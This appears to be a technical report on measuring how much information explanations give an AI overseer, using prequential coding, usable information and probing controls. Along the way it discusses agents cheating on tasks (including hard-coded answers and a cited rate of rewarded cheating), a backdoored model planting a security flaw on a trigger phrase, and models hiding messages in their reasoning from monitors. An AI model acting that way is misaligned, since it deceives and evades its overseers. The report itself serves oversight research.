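Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, ran the prequential code with and without explanations written by people. They used 10,000 pairs of sentences, and the task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, a couple is dancing in a crowd in the first sentence and alone in the second, and the explanation is that being in a crowd means not being alone. The explanations made the code much shorter, and marking the relevant words in the sentences shortened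 it even more. But the code was for the correct answers, not a model's decisions, and the explanations were written to justify those answers. Such an explanation can give the answer away, and the explanations shortened the code even when the learner never saw the sentences.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied prequential coding to a model's behaviour. They asked language models questions such as where a Welsh football club has its headquarters, and supplied a passage with a false answer, such as Ankara. The model could answer from the passage or from memory. Four explanation methods scored the words of the passage by importance, and a small neural network predicted from the five highest scores which source the model had used. Sun and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which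 followed similar trends to the code lengths. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, the best method typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used, and the two worst removed about 9%. However, the network received only the five scores, without the words they belonged to. The code lengths also compare the methods only with one another, so they do not show what any method adds for someone who has read the question and the passage.

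An experimenter also has to decide when the overseer gets each explanation. In the version above, the overseer reads it before predicting the decision it explains. The overseer could instead get explanations only for past decisions and predict each new decision without an explanation. The saving would then measure what the overseer learns from the explanations about the target model in general. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses nearly this design. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from different numbers of examples, with explanations available during training but not in the test. The paper scores the student by accuracy, but adding up the student's log losses as it learns would give a prequential count.

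The two versions can rank explanations differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares AI judges that read an explanation before predicting a model's answers with student models trained on the explanations. For explanations that put importance scores into a fixed sentence template, the two rankings agreed weakly or ran in opposite directions, so gains for the judges did not carry over to the students.

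### The number of decisions can reverse a ranking

The main criticism of the method is that its result can depend on how many outcomes the experimenter happened to collect. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. In their example, each input is a string of d binary digits, and the outcome depends on whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd or even. The learner's representation is either the raw string or a copy of the outcome that is sometimes wrong.

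The noisy copy helps the learner predict outcomes immediately, but never perfectly. With the raw string, the learner can only guess at first. But each outcome gives it one linear equation about the secret positions, and once it has d independent equations, it can solve them and predict every later outcome with certainty.

Suppose d is 100 and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that uses this error rate needs 0.469 bits for every outcome, however many there are. The raw string takes one bit for each new equation, so about 100 bits in total and none after that.

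| Outcomes sent | Noisy copy | Raw string |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 bits | about 100 bits |
| 213 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 469 bits | 100 bits |

An explanation can resemble either the noisy copy or the raw string. A target model that announces what it will do, and is wrong one time in ten, gives the overseer a noisy copy of its decision. An explanation is more like the raw string if it lists a hundred facts about the model's internal state that determine the decision by a rule the overseer has yet to discover.

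Whitney and colleagues found such reversals in real data. On 60 MNIST images, a representation from a network trained to reconstruct the digits gave a code about a quarter shorter than one from a network trained on CIFAR-10. On 31,936 images, the reconstruction network's code was more than twice as long as the CIFAR-10 network's. The ELMo layer that was best for predicting parts of speech was also different with 461 words than with 474,838.

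These reversals are sometimes correct. An overseer who will see only 100 decisions is better off with the noisy copy, and Whitney and colleagues accept that scores that depend on a data set's size can be reasonable when no more data will come. The danger is testing explanations on 100 decisions and then choosing one for an overseer who will see a million.

The noisy copy also illustrates their other complaint, that if the outcomes can't be predicted perfectly, the code length grows without limit as more of them arrive, so it mostly measures the size of the data set. A saving has the same problem. If the losses in the worked example stayed at 0.7 and 0.4 for another 900 decisions, the saving would rise from 27 bits to 297, though the explanations would be no better. Dividing by the number of decisions helps, but the result still rises from 0.27 bits per decision towards 0.30.

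### Surplus and excess description length

Whitney and colleagues' solution is to decide in advance what loss ε is good enough, and to count only the bits spent above it:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

L(i) is the learner's average loss on new outcomes after seeing i of them, and the sum continues indefinitely. This sum, the surplus description length, is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at ε. Once the curve drops below the line and stays there, further data doesn't change the sum. If the data runs out before then, the experimenter can report only a lower bound.

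With ε set to 0.5 in the worked example, the overseer with explanations has a surplus of 8 bits, 5 from the first block and 3 from the second, provided that its loss stays below 0.5. The overseer without explanations has accumulated 29 bits of loss in excess of ε, and its loss has not yet fallen to 0.5, so its surplus is more than 29 bits.

ε has to be small when misbehaviour is rare. If an agent cheats on 5% of tasks, an overseer who knows only this rate and predicts a 5% chance of cheating every time has an average loss of 0.286 bits. With ε at 0.3, that overseer would count as having learned the task.

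Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the chosen target with the loss that the trained model actually reaches on new test data:

EDL = L(preq) − n × (final test loss)

Donoway and colleagues ask whether further training brings out an ability that a language model already had or teaches it a new one. They use excess description length, which measures how much the model learned from the training examples that also helps on new ones. It is zero on average for random labels. Experimenters can compute it from ordinary training records, without knowing the best achievable loss.

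The excess would be a poor score for explanations, however. If the final test losses in the worked example are 0.7 without explanations and 0.4 with them, the excess is 9 bits without and 12 bits with, even though the explanations saved 27 bits. The excess is higher with explanations because the overseer had more to learn. An explanation clear enough to be read without any learning could bring the excess down to zero.

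Donoway and colleagues also calculate that a rule that removes Δ bits of uncertainty on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by only π × Δ. For example, an explanation that removes one bit of uncertainty about what an agent will do in a situation that arises once in a thousand tasks adds 0.001 bits per task. Any average over tasks, including the saving, weights rare cases in the same way.

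### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what can be learned from what looks random to an observer with limited computing power. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that gives the shortest two-part code for the data D:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the structure that such an observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

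They illustrate the difference with three elementary cellular automata, one-row relatives of the Game of Life whose rules are equally short to write down. Language models trained to predict the result of 48 steps quickly mastered rule 15, whose patterns are periodic, so it had little entropy or epiplexity. The models made no progress on rule 30, which therefore had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. They kept improving on rule 54 with more computation, and it had the most epiplexity of the three.

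The same distinction applies to target models. If a model makes its choices with a secure pseudorandom number generator, every choice looks like a coin toss to any realistic overseer. If an explanation reveals the generator and its seed, the overseer can predict every choice with certainty.

The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is again to measure the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. Finzi and colleagues regard this as a heuristic, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be a bound. Their more rigorous method, which trains a student model on data that a teacher model generates, takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank data sets similarly.

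The saving from explanations is also a difference between two upper bounds. Each run gives the code length that one learner achieved, and a better learner might have achieved a shorter one. The 27 bits could therefore come from new information in the explanations, or from a pattern in X that the overseer missed without them. For the same reason, the saving per decision can be larger or smaller than the conditional mutual information I(O;Z|X), even on average.

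### The order of the cases

The count depends on which cases come first, because learners predict worst early on. Suppose again that an agent cheats on 5% of tasks. There is a 60% chance that the first ten tasks include no cheating. An overseer who concludes from them that the agent almost never cheats, and puts the chance at 0.1%, needs 10 bits to encode the first case of cheating. An overseer who had stayed at 5% would need 4.3 bits.

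Large networks are prone to such early mistakes. In one of Blier and Ollivier's runs on CIFAR-10, the network predicted better than chance after 1,000 images, but needed 5,000 before its total code was shorter than the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier reduce this lag by letting Alice and Bob switch between models as the data grows. Perez and colleagues do something similar with ten kinds of model, and add log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to each block after the first to tell Bob which one to use.

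The usual remedy for order effects is to shuffle the cases several times and average the results. Sun and colleagues used ten shuffles, and Perez and colleagues used five random seeds. This is harder with human overseers, because a person can't forget the cases and start again. An experimenter would need a new group of people for each order, and separate groups with and without explanations. Averaging over shuffled orders also hides changes over time, such as a target model behaving differently after an update.

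### Overseers who arrive already trained

The standard code assumes a learner that starts out knowing nothing, so the first block takes one bit per yes-or-no decision. People and language models already know a great deal when they start, so Donoway and colleagues' version of the code suits them better because it scores the learner's own predictions from the first case onwards. If the overseer in the worked example began with average losses of 0.8 bits per decision without explanations and 0.5 with them, the first block would take 8 and 5 bits instead of 10 each. The totals would be 77 and 47 bits, and the saving would rise from 27 bits to 30.

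Prior knowledge can also make explanations less useful. Perez and colleagues tested how much it helps a model to see which paragraphs answer the parts of a complicated question. These hints shortened the code for a network trained from scratch, but less so for one with the same architecture that had already been trained on ordinary text. A saving measured with a small untrained network may therefore overstate how much the same explanations would help an experienced overseer.

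Some of an experienced overseer's early losses may come from unfamiliarity with the answer format rather than with the target model. A language model acting as overseer might correctly predict what the target model will do, but write "Probably yes" when the experimenter's code expects "Yes". Donoway and colleagues show that learning the answer format can dominate the early part of the curve, and recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer.

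A few cases can also teach a trained overseer a lot, if they show which of several familiar patterns the target model follows. Donoway and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no outcome can supply many bits about the underlying rule, which is right if that outcome is very surprising. Averaged over both possible answers, though, a yes-or-no outcome can supply at most one bit about anything. An overseer choosing between 16 equally likely accounts of a target model therefore needs at least four such outcomes on average to identify the right one, while an explanation that names it supplies all four bits at once.

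## What does mutual-information probing measure, and can the overseer use it?

Mutual information leaves out the extra bits a learner needs while it is still learning, which a prequential count includes. Whitney and colleagues place it at the far right of the learning curve, where a learner able to represent any pattern has seen unlimited data and predicts as well as possible. Some researchers argue that probes should measure mutual information. Their argument matters for explanations too, since a probe given a model's internal numbers and an overseer given an explanation both have to predict something from a message.

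### From log loss to a bound on mutual information

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for each word in a sentence. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so they can help distinguish the noun "love" in "love is blind" from the verb "love" in "they love it". Researchers train probes to predict properties such as part of speech from the representation.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

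I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

The first term is easy to estimate from how often each part of speech occurs. The second depends on the true probabilities p(t|r), which nobody knows. A probe gives its own probabilities q(t|r), though, and an experimenter can measure its average log loss, written H_q(T|R). Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits this loss in two:

H_q(T|R) = E[−log₂ p(t|r)] + E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]

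The first part is H(T|R). The second is the average number of bits the probe wastes because its probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is never negative. The probe's loss is therefore at least H(T|R), which gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations carry at least 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech. A worse probe with a loss of 0.60 bits would have shown only that they carry at least 3.01 bits. Because a better probe gives a bound closer to the real figure, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best.

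This went against the usual advice to keep probes simple, in case a complex probe learns the task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between the two, because a probe can learn to predict the property from the representation only if the information is there. Memorising the training examples doesn't lower the loss, which is measured on words in a separate test set.

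### Control functions and gain

A high I(T;R) for parts of speech may only mean that the representation identifies the word, since most words are nearly always the same part of speech. To find out what the context adds, Pimentel and colleagues use a control function c, which keeps some of what is in R and discards the rest. They adapted the idea from control tasks, which have randomly assigned answers. Their control functions replace each representation with a fixed list of numbers for the word, whatever the sentence. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

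gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

Anyone who has R can compute c(R), so the gain equals the conditional mutual information I(T;R|c(R)). This has the same form as I(Y;Z|X), with the word, c(R), in place of X, which is what the overseer already sees.

The subtraction works only because R contains everything in c(R), and an explanation rarely contains everything in X. Suppose X alone gives 0.20 bits about whether an agent cheated, and the explanation alone gives 0.05 bits, none of them in X. Subtracting the bits X gives from the bits the explanation gives yields −0.15 bits, although the explanation adds 0.05 bits to what X gives.

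In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) avoid this by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline together with the representation. The difference between their losses measures what the representation adds. In ELMo, the model that Voita and Titov probed, simple subtraction gave the first context-dependent layer 0.20 bits about parts of speech beyond the word itself, and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent gap between the layers arose because the second layer had lost information that the word alone could supply. An experimenter testing explanations should likewise give the overseer X both with and without the explanation.

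### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues measured the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. They tested parts of speech and dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being the subject of a verb. The main control was fastText, which gives each word a list of numbers (a vector) learned from large amounts of text. Some of the results, in bits:

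| Property and language | Uncertainty at the start | Left after the fastText vector | Left after BERT | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Part of speech, Tamil | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
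| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but its largest gain, in English, was about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

That percentage understates BERT's contribution. In English, the fastText vectors left one bit of uncertainty about the dependency label, and BERT removed more than half of it. An overseer should likewise compare the information an explanation adds with the uncertainty that X leaves, since the explanation can't remove more than that.

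A true gain can't be negative. The estimates for Turkish and Tamil are negative because each probe's loss exceeds the true entropy by an unknown amount, and in those languages the excess was larger for the BERT probe than for the fastText probe.

A second control gave each word an arbitrary code. A perfect reader would learn as much from these codes as from the fastText vectors, because both identify the word. But in Tamil, where the probes had only 6,329 words of training text, the arbitrary codes left 1.57 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and the fastText vectors left 0.47. Similar words have similar fastText vectors, so a probe can make a good guess about a word it has never seen. An arbitrary code for a new word doesn't help the probe. The estimates therefore depended on both how much information there was and how easily a probe could use it.

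### Why the representation adds nothing to the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also prove a result that undermines their own definition. BERT computes its representations from the sentence S by a fixed calculation. By the data processing inequality, the representations can't carry more information about T than S does. If no two sentences have the same representations, a reader could also work backwards from the representations to the sentence, so they can't carry less either:

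I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S)

The two amounts are therefore equal. With perfect probes, the gain would measure only how much a sentence reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. That depends on the language, so the gain would be the same for BERT as for any other model that keeps sentences distinct, even one that only assigned each possible sentence a number.

The proof assumes that representations are unique, which Pimentel and colleagues considered very likely but did not prove. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for the standard design of today's text-generating models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the starting weights are random, then with probability one different prompts lead to different internal states, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons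 across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact prompt from the states in one layer. Two prompts can still share a state if someone deliberately gives two words the same vector or rounds the numbers coarsely.

### The same argument applied to an overseer

Suppose that an overseer has the target model's weights and its input, and that a program computes the explanation from them. Everything in Z then follows from X, so

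H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X) and I(Y;Z|X) = 0

The explanation adds zero bits for an ideal reader who has the model's weights, however good the explanation is. Even a proof that the model will plant a security flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase would add nothing. Randomness in the explanation's wording doesn't change this unless it also influences the output, as it does in a chain of thought. The first section described a similar result for a reader who has the input and the prediction, but this one goes further because an ideal reader with the weights could also work out what the model would do on every other input.

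An overseer who lacks the weights can gain bits from an explanation of the model's internals, but may learn only what the input already shows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods in which one language model reads another's internal states and answers questions about them in words. A typical question was which currency is used in a country named in the input. With a Llama model, the better method was right 64% of the time on average, and the same model also scored 64% when given only the input text. With a Ministral model, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%.

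Li and colleagues conclude that these questions can't show whether such methods reveal anything about the target model beyond its input. But the comparison has the same weakness that Hewitt and colleagues found in simple subtraction. Two readers can each answer 64% of the questions correctly but get different ones right, so equal scores don't prove that the internal states add nothing to the text. A test that gives one reader both the text and the internal states would settle whether the states add anything.

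### The encrypted message

The zero-bit result is correct, but it applies to a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that an opponent has encrypted with RSA, a common encryption scheme. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power can recover the original text, so the encrypted messages carry as much information about the opponent's plans as the originals do. Decrypting them adds zero bits in Shannon's sense, but a reader with limited computing power can't use them until they are decrypted.

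An overseer who has a model's weights is in a similar position. The weights determine everything the model will do, but no one can read its behaviour off billions of numbers. Unlike someone who intercepts an encrypted message, the overseer can run the model. But a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase may seem honest in every run the overseer has time for. An explanation that names the phrase reveals this behaviour to the overseer, as decryption reveals the content of a message.

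Whitney and colleagues point out that mutual information doesn't account for how many examples a reader needs, how much computation the reader needs, or what form the information comes in. Finzi and colleagues add the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing only against itself. The rules and the training method are short, so in Shannon's terms the trained network contains little information that was not already in them. Finzi and colleagues consider that conclusion plainly wrong. Pimentel and colleagues also ended by urging researchers to study how easily a reader can extract information, though they offered no way to measure this.

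### Usable information

Xu and colleagues' measure replaces the ideal reader with a limited one. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an explanation z and gives a probability f[z](y) to each outcome y. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average log loss of the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[z](y)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader has no explanation. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

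I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require V to include rules that ignore the explanation, so usable information is never negative on average. It can still be negative for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes and the first section's worked example showed.

The arrow shows direction because usable information, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product carries about them.

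Hewitt and colleagues extended the measure to readers who already know something. In this report's notation, their conditional form is

I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

which is the number of bits the explanation adds for a reader limited to the rules in V. In reply to Pimentel and colleagues, they argue that probing should never have aimed to estimate mutual information.

Computation can create usable information, although the data processing inequality prevents it from creating mutual information. If X is the encrypted message, t is the decryption procedure and V is the set of rules for interpreting ordinary text, then t(X) carries usable information about the opponent's plans while X carries almost none. Similarly, removing noise from a medical scan can't add information for an ideal observer, but it can help a doctor or a small neural network find a tumour. *Observer-usable Information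 as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (Lu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes scoring images by their usable information, and warns that the processing has to suit the observer.

### One explanation, two readers

Suppose an agent's program has two settings, each on or off with equal probability and independently of the other. The program cheats if exactly one of them is on. A weak reader can predict from only one fact at a time, while a strong reader can combine facts.

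The overseer can see both settings, and the explanation states that exactly one is on. Neither setting alone reveals anything about cheating, so the weak reader starts with one bit of uncertainty, which the explanation removes. The strong reader had already worked it out and gains no information.

The order reverses if the overseer can see only the first setting and the explanation gives the second. The strong reader combines the two settings and gains one bit, while the weak reader gains nothing because it can't combine them and neither is useful alone.

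| What the overseer sees | What the explanation states | Bits for the weak reader | Bits for the strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings | Exactly one is on | 1 | 0 |
| The first setting | The second setting | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that saves the reader reasoning helps a weak reader most, while one that supplies missing facts may help a strong reader most. Improving the overseer can therefore raise or lower the number of bits an explanation adds. Mutual information measures what the strongest possible reader could learn, and it is zero bits in the first row and one bit in the second. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a property but little that a linear probe can use.

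Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, generalise usable information in a way that allows such comparisons. They replace log loss with any score u that the experimenter cares about, such as accuracy. If U_V is the highest average score that any rule in V achieves, the generalised measure is

I_V^u(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X)

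To measure the gap between what two readers can extract from the same text, we can calculate this for each reader and subtract. In the second row of the table, the explanation raises the strong reader's accuracy from 50% to 100% and leaves the weak reader's at 50%, a gap of 50 percentage points. A text in French would produce a gap between readers who know French and those who know only English. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues designed the measure to detect messages that a model hides in its reasoning for readers who know the code, but it could also compare a human reviewer with an AI monitor.

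They prefer accuracy partly because differences in style affect the probabilities language models assign, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. But accuracy can miss real information, as it did for paresis in the second section.

### The count depends on the chosen readers

Usable information solves the encryption problem by making the number depend on V, but someone has to choose V. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *RORA* how much that choice can matter. They scored written reasons for the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, by how much usable information they added to the question. With a small language model as the reader, reasons that only stated the answer scored 0.67, while relevant facts collected by people scored 0.12.

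Jiang and colleagues wanted to reward reasons that justify an answer, so they trained the reader to ignore wording that gives the answer away. The score for the bare answers fell to 0.04 and the score for the facts stayed at 0.12, so the facts now ranked higher. When they used a different language model as the reader, the score for the facts rose to 0.38.

Ignoring giveaway wording makes sense when judging the quality of an argument, but it would be a mistake when looking for cheating, because the overseer should notice wording like "I hard-coded the answers".

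Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property, and advise researchers to choose it for reasons outside the theory. In oversight, the obvious choice is to base V on who will read the explanation. An experimenter can set V to the rules a given AI monitor could learn, but nobody can list the rules available to a person. Usable information also assumes that the reader has found the best rule in V. An overseer who misjudges what a suspicious remark means, as in the first section, gains less information than the measured amount.

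Anwar, Bakker and colleagues distinguish two ways a real monitor can fall short of an ideal one. The first, the information gap, is failing to work out from the chain of thought what the model will do. The second, elicitation error, is misjudging whether the output counts as misbehaviour. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are not yet good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

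### How well can anyone estimate these numbers?

Mutual information is hard to estimate when it is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit for methods that guarantee a lower bound with 99% confidence while assuming nothing about the probabilities involved. From N samples, such a method will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million.

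The limit exists because a sample can't reliably distinguish a large pool of programs from an unlimited one. If a model writes a thousand programs, they would probably all be different even if it were choosing from a pool of about 150 million. A safe bound has to allow for that pool, and picking one program from it takes about 27 bits.

One popular kind of mutual-information estimator trains a neural network to pick out the true partner of each item from a batch of candidates. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' estimate of I(O;Z|X) has a similar limit. They divide the probability of an output given its own chain of thought by its average probability over 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. The output's own chain is one of the 16, so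 the ratio can't exceed 16 and the estimate can't exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

Some estimators have no such ceiling but are unstable. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that the variance of these estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In the paper's tests, existing estimators also failed to satisfy basic properties of mutual information, including the data processing inequality. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three families of estimators and found that each could outperform the others in some settings.

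Mutual information is easier to estimate when a few underlying factors account for the link between two complicated variables. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) got reliable estimates for such variables from as few as 256 samples of 500 numbers each. Their procedure also flags estimates that it can't support, which the usual methods don't.

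These problems mostly affect O, because a program can contain hundreds of bits. The label Y is yes or no, so an explanation can carry at most one bit about it, well below all of these ceilings. The difficulty with Y is that misbehaviour may be rare, which would make the quantities tiny.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, if V is not too complex and its rules never give extreme probabilities. The guarantee is too loose to help much here. If no rule gives any outcome a probability below 1 in 128, the guaranteed margin of error for 10,000 labelled tasks, at 90% confidence, is at least 0.34 bits, which is more than the 0.286 bits of total uncertainty in the first section's example.

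The actual error is usually much smaller, especially if the reader's rule is fixed in advance. For the overseer in that example, who gains 0.110 bits per task, 1,000 labelled tasks would usually give an estimate within 0.04 bits of the true value, and 10,000 would usually give one within about 0.013. Measuring rarer misbehaviour takes far more tasks. At the 0.06% rate of rewarded cheating that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, a sample of 1,000 tasks would more likely than not contain no cheating.

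## Do the bits come from the explanation or from its reader?

Usable information depends on a particular reader, so a high count does not show whether the explanation or the reader supplied the bits. An overseer who knows a lot about coding agents might predict their behaviour well after reading an explanation, but mostly because of what they already knew. Researchers first ran into this problem with probes. A probe that names a word's part of speech from a model's internal numbers may have found the answer in those numbers or memorised which words are nouns.

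### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe could have memorised. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a real task, such as giving each word in a collection of English sentences one of 45 part-of-speech labels.
2. For each distinct word, draw one of the same 45 labels at random, with the same frequencies as the real labels. Every occurrence of the word gets that label, so if "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. This is the control task.
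3. Train one probe on the real labels and an identical one on the random labels, using the same representations.
4. Subtract one accuracy from the other:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Each word's random label is unrelated to the others, so a probe has to memorise the labels one at a time and can only guess the label of a word that wasn't in its training text.

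Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo. The figures are percentages, and selectivity is in percentage points:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task. Shrinking it to 10 units removed much of the probe's ability to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, randomly switches off parts of it during training. At a typical setting, it slightly lowered the large probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

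A selectivity of 4.5 means that the probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its success with the real one is weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. The figure does not measure how many points of the accuracy came from the representation.

The control can also reverse the ranking of two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

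### Is "encoded or learned" a real choice?

As the previous section explained, Pimentel and colleagues regard "encoded or learned" as a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction. They write the probe's average log loss as

log loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

where T is the property, R is the representation, and the last term is the number of bits the probe wastes through wrong probabilities. The loss can be low because the representation is informative, or because the probe has learned the task well and wastes little.

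Pimentel and colleagues have the stronger argument about a single result, because a low loss shows that the information was in the representation, however much the probe had to learn. The distinction matters when someone compares two results. If the loss is 0.1 bits lower on one layer than on another, the first layer may hold more information, or it may just be easier for the probe to learn from.

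Zhu and Rudzicz also prove that two ways of adding a control are equivalent. Control tasks randomise the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues' control functions can randomise the representation. If both are measured in log loss and the randomisation is perfect, the errors of the two methods differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

The proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because each one depends on the word, which the representation identifies. If the labels were independent, no probe could have reached 92.8% on them.

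The experiments give the equivalence little support either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish, and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call the agreement high because switching between accuracy and log loss within one method gives similar correlations, but those are also below 0.2. An experimenter could easily pick a different probe depending on which control they used.

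### Charging for what the reader memorises

Prequential coding exposes memorising in another way. Voita and Titov ran it on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a large probe that was known to have low selectivity:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
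| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random labels are less than six points apart, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. What the probe has learned about some words helps it predict the real labels of similar words, but doesn't help it predict the random label of a new word.

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. On this layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, because the word alone determines its random label, while its real label can depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). Selectivity would be negative for this layer, but the real labels still gave a much shorter code than the random ones.

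Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov did not need to, and their code lengths stayed stable across ten combinations of probe depth and size.

An overseer who memorises accidental links between an agent's phrases and its behaviour adds to the code length in the same way. But the code length includes only what the overseer learns during the experiment. It excludes the large amount of knowledge that a language model acting as overseer already has from its earlier training.

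### Do random labels test only the probe?

Control tasks assume that a representation can't contain random labels, so any success at predicting them must come from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by changing the representation, using both GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and an untrained copy with random weights. They also compared ordinary probes with a method that has no separate probe. It places a short trainable prefix before the sentence and has the model itself produce the label.

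| Method | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, untrained copy | Real labels, untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.6% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% | 38.8% |

Accuracy on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe, since replacing the model lowered it for every method. It fell because a trained model's representations make words easier to tell apart, which makes their labels easier to memorise.

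The two baselines rank prompting differently. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, which would make it the worst. But on the untrained copy, it barely beat always guessing the most common part of speech, which scores 12.6%, so it seems to learn the least by itself. With prompting, the model being studied does most of the memorising, and subtracting accuracies can't separate what the model memorises from what the prompt learns.

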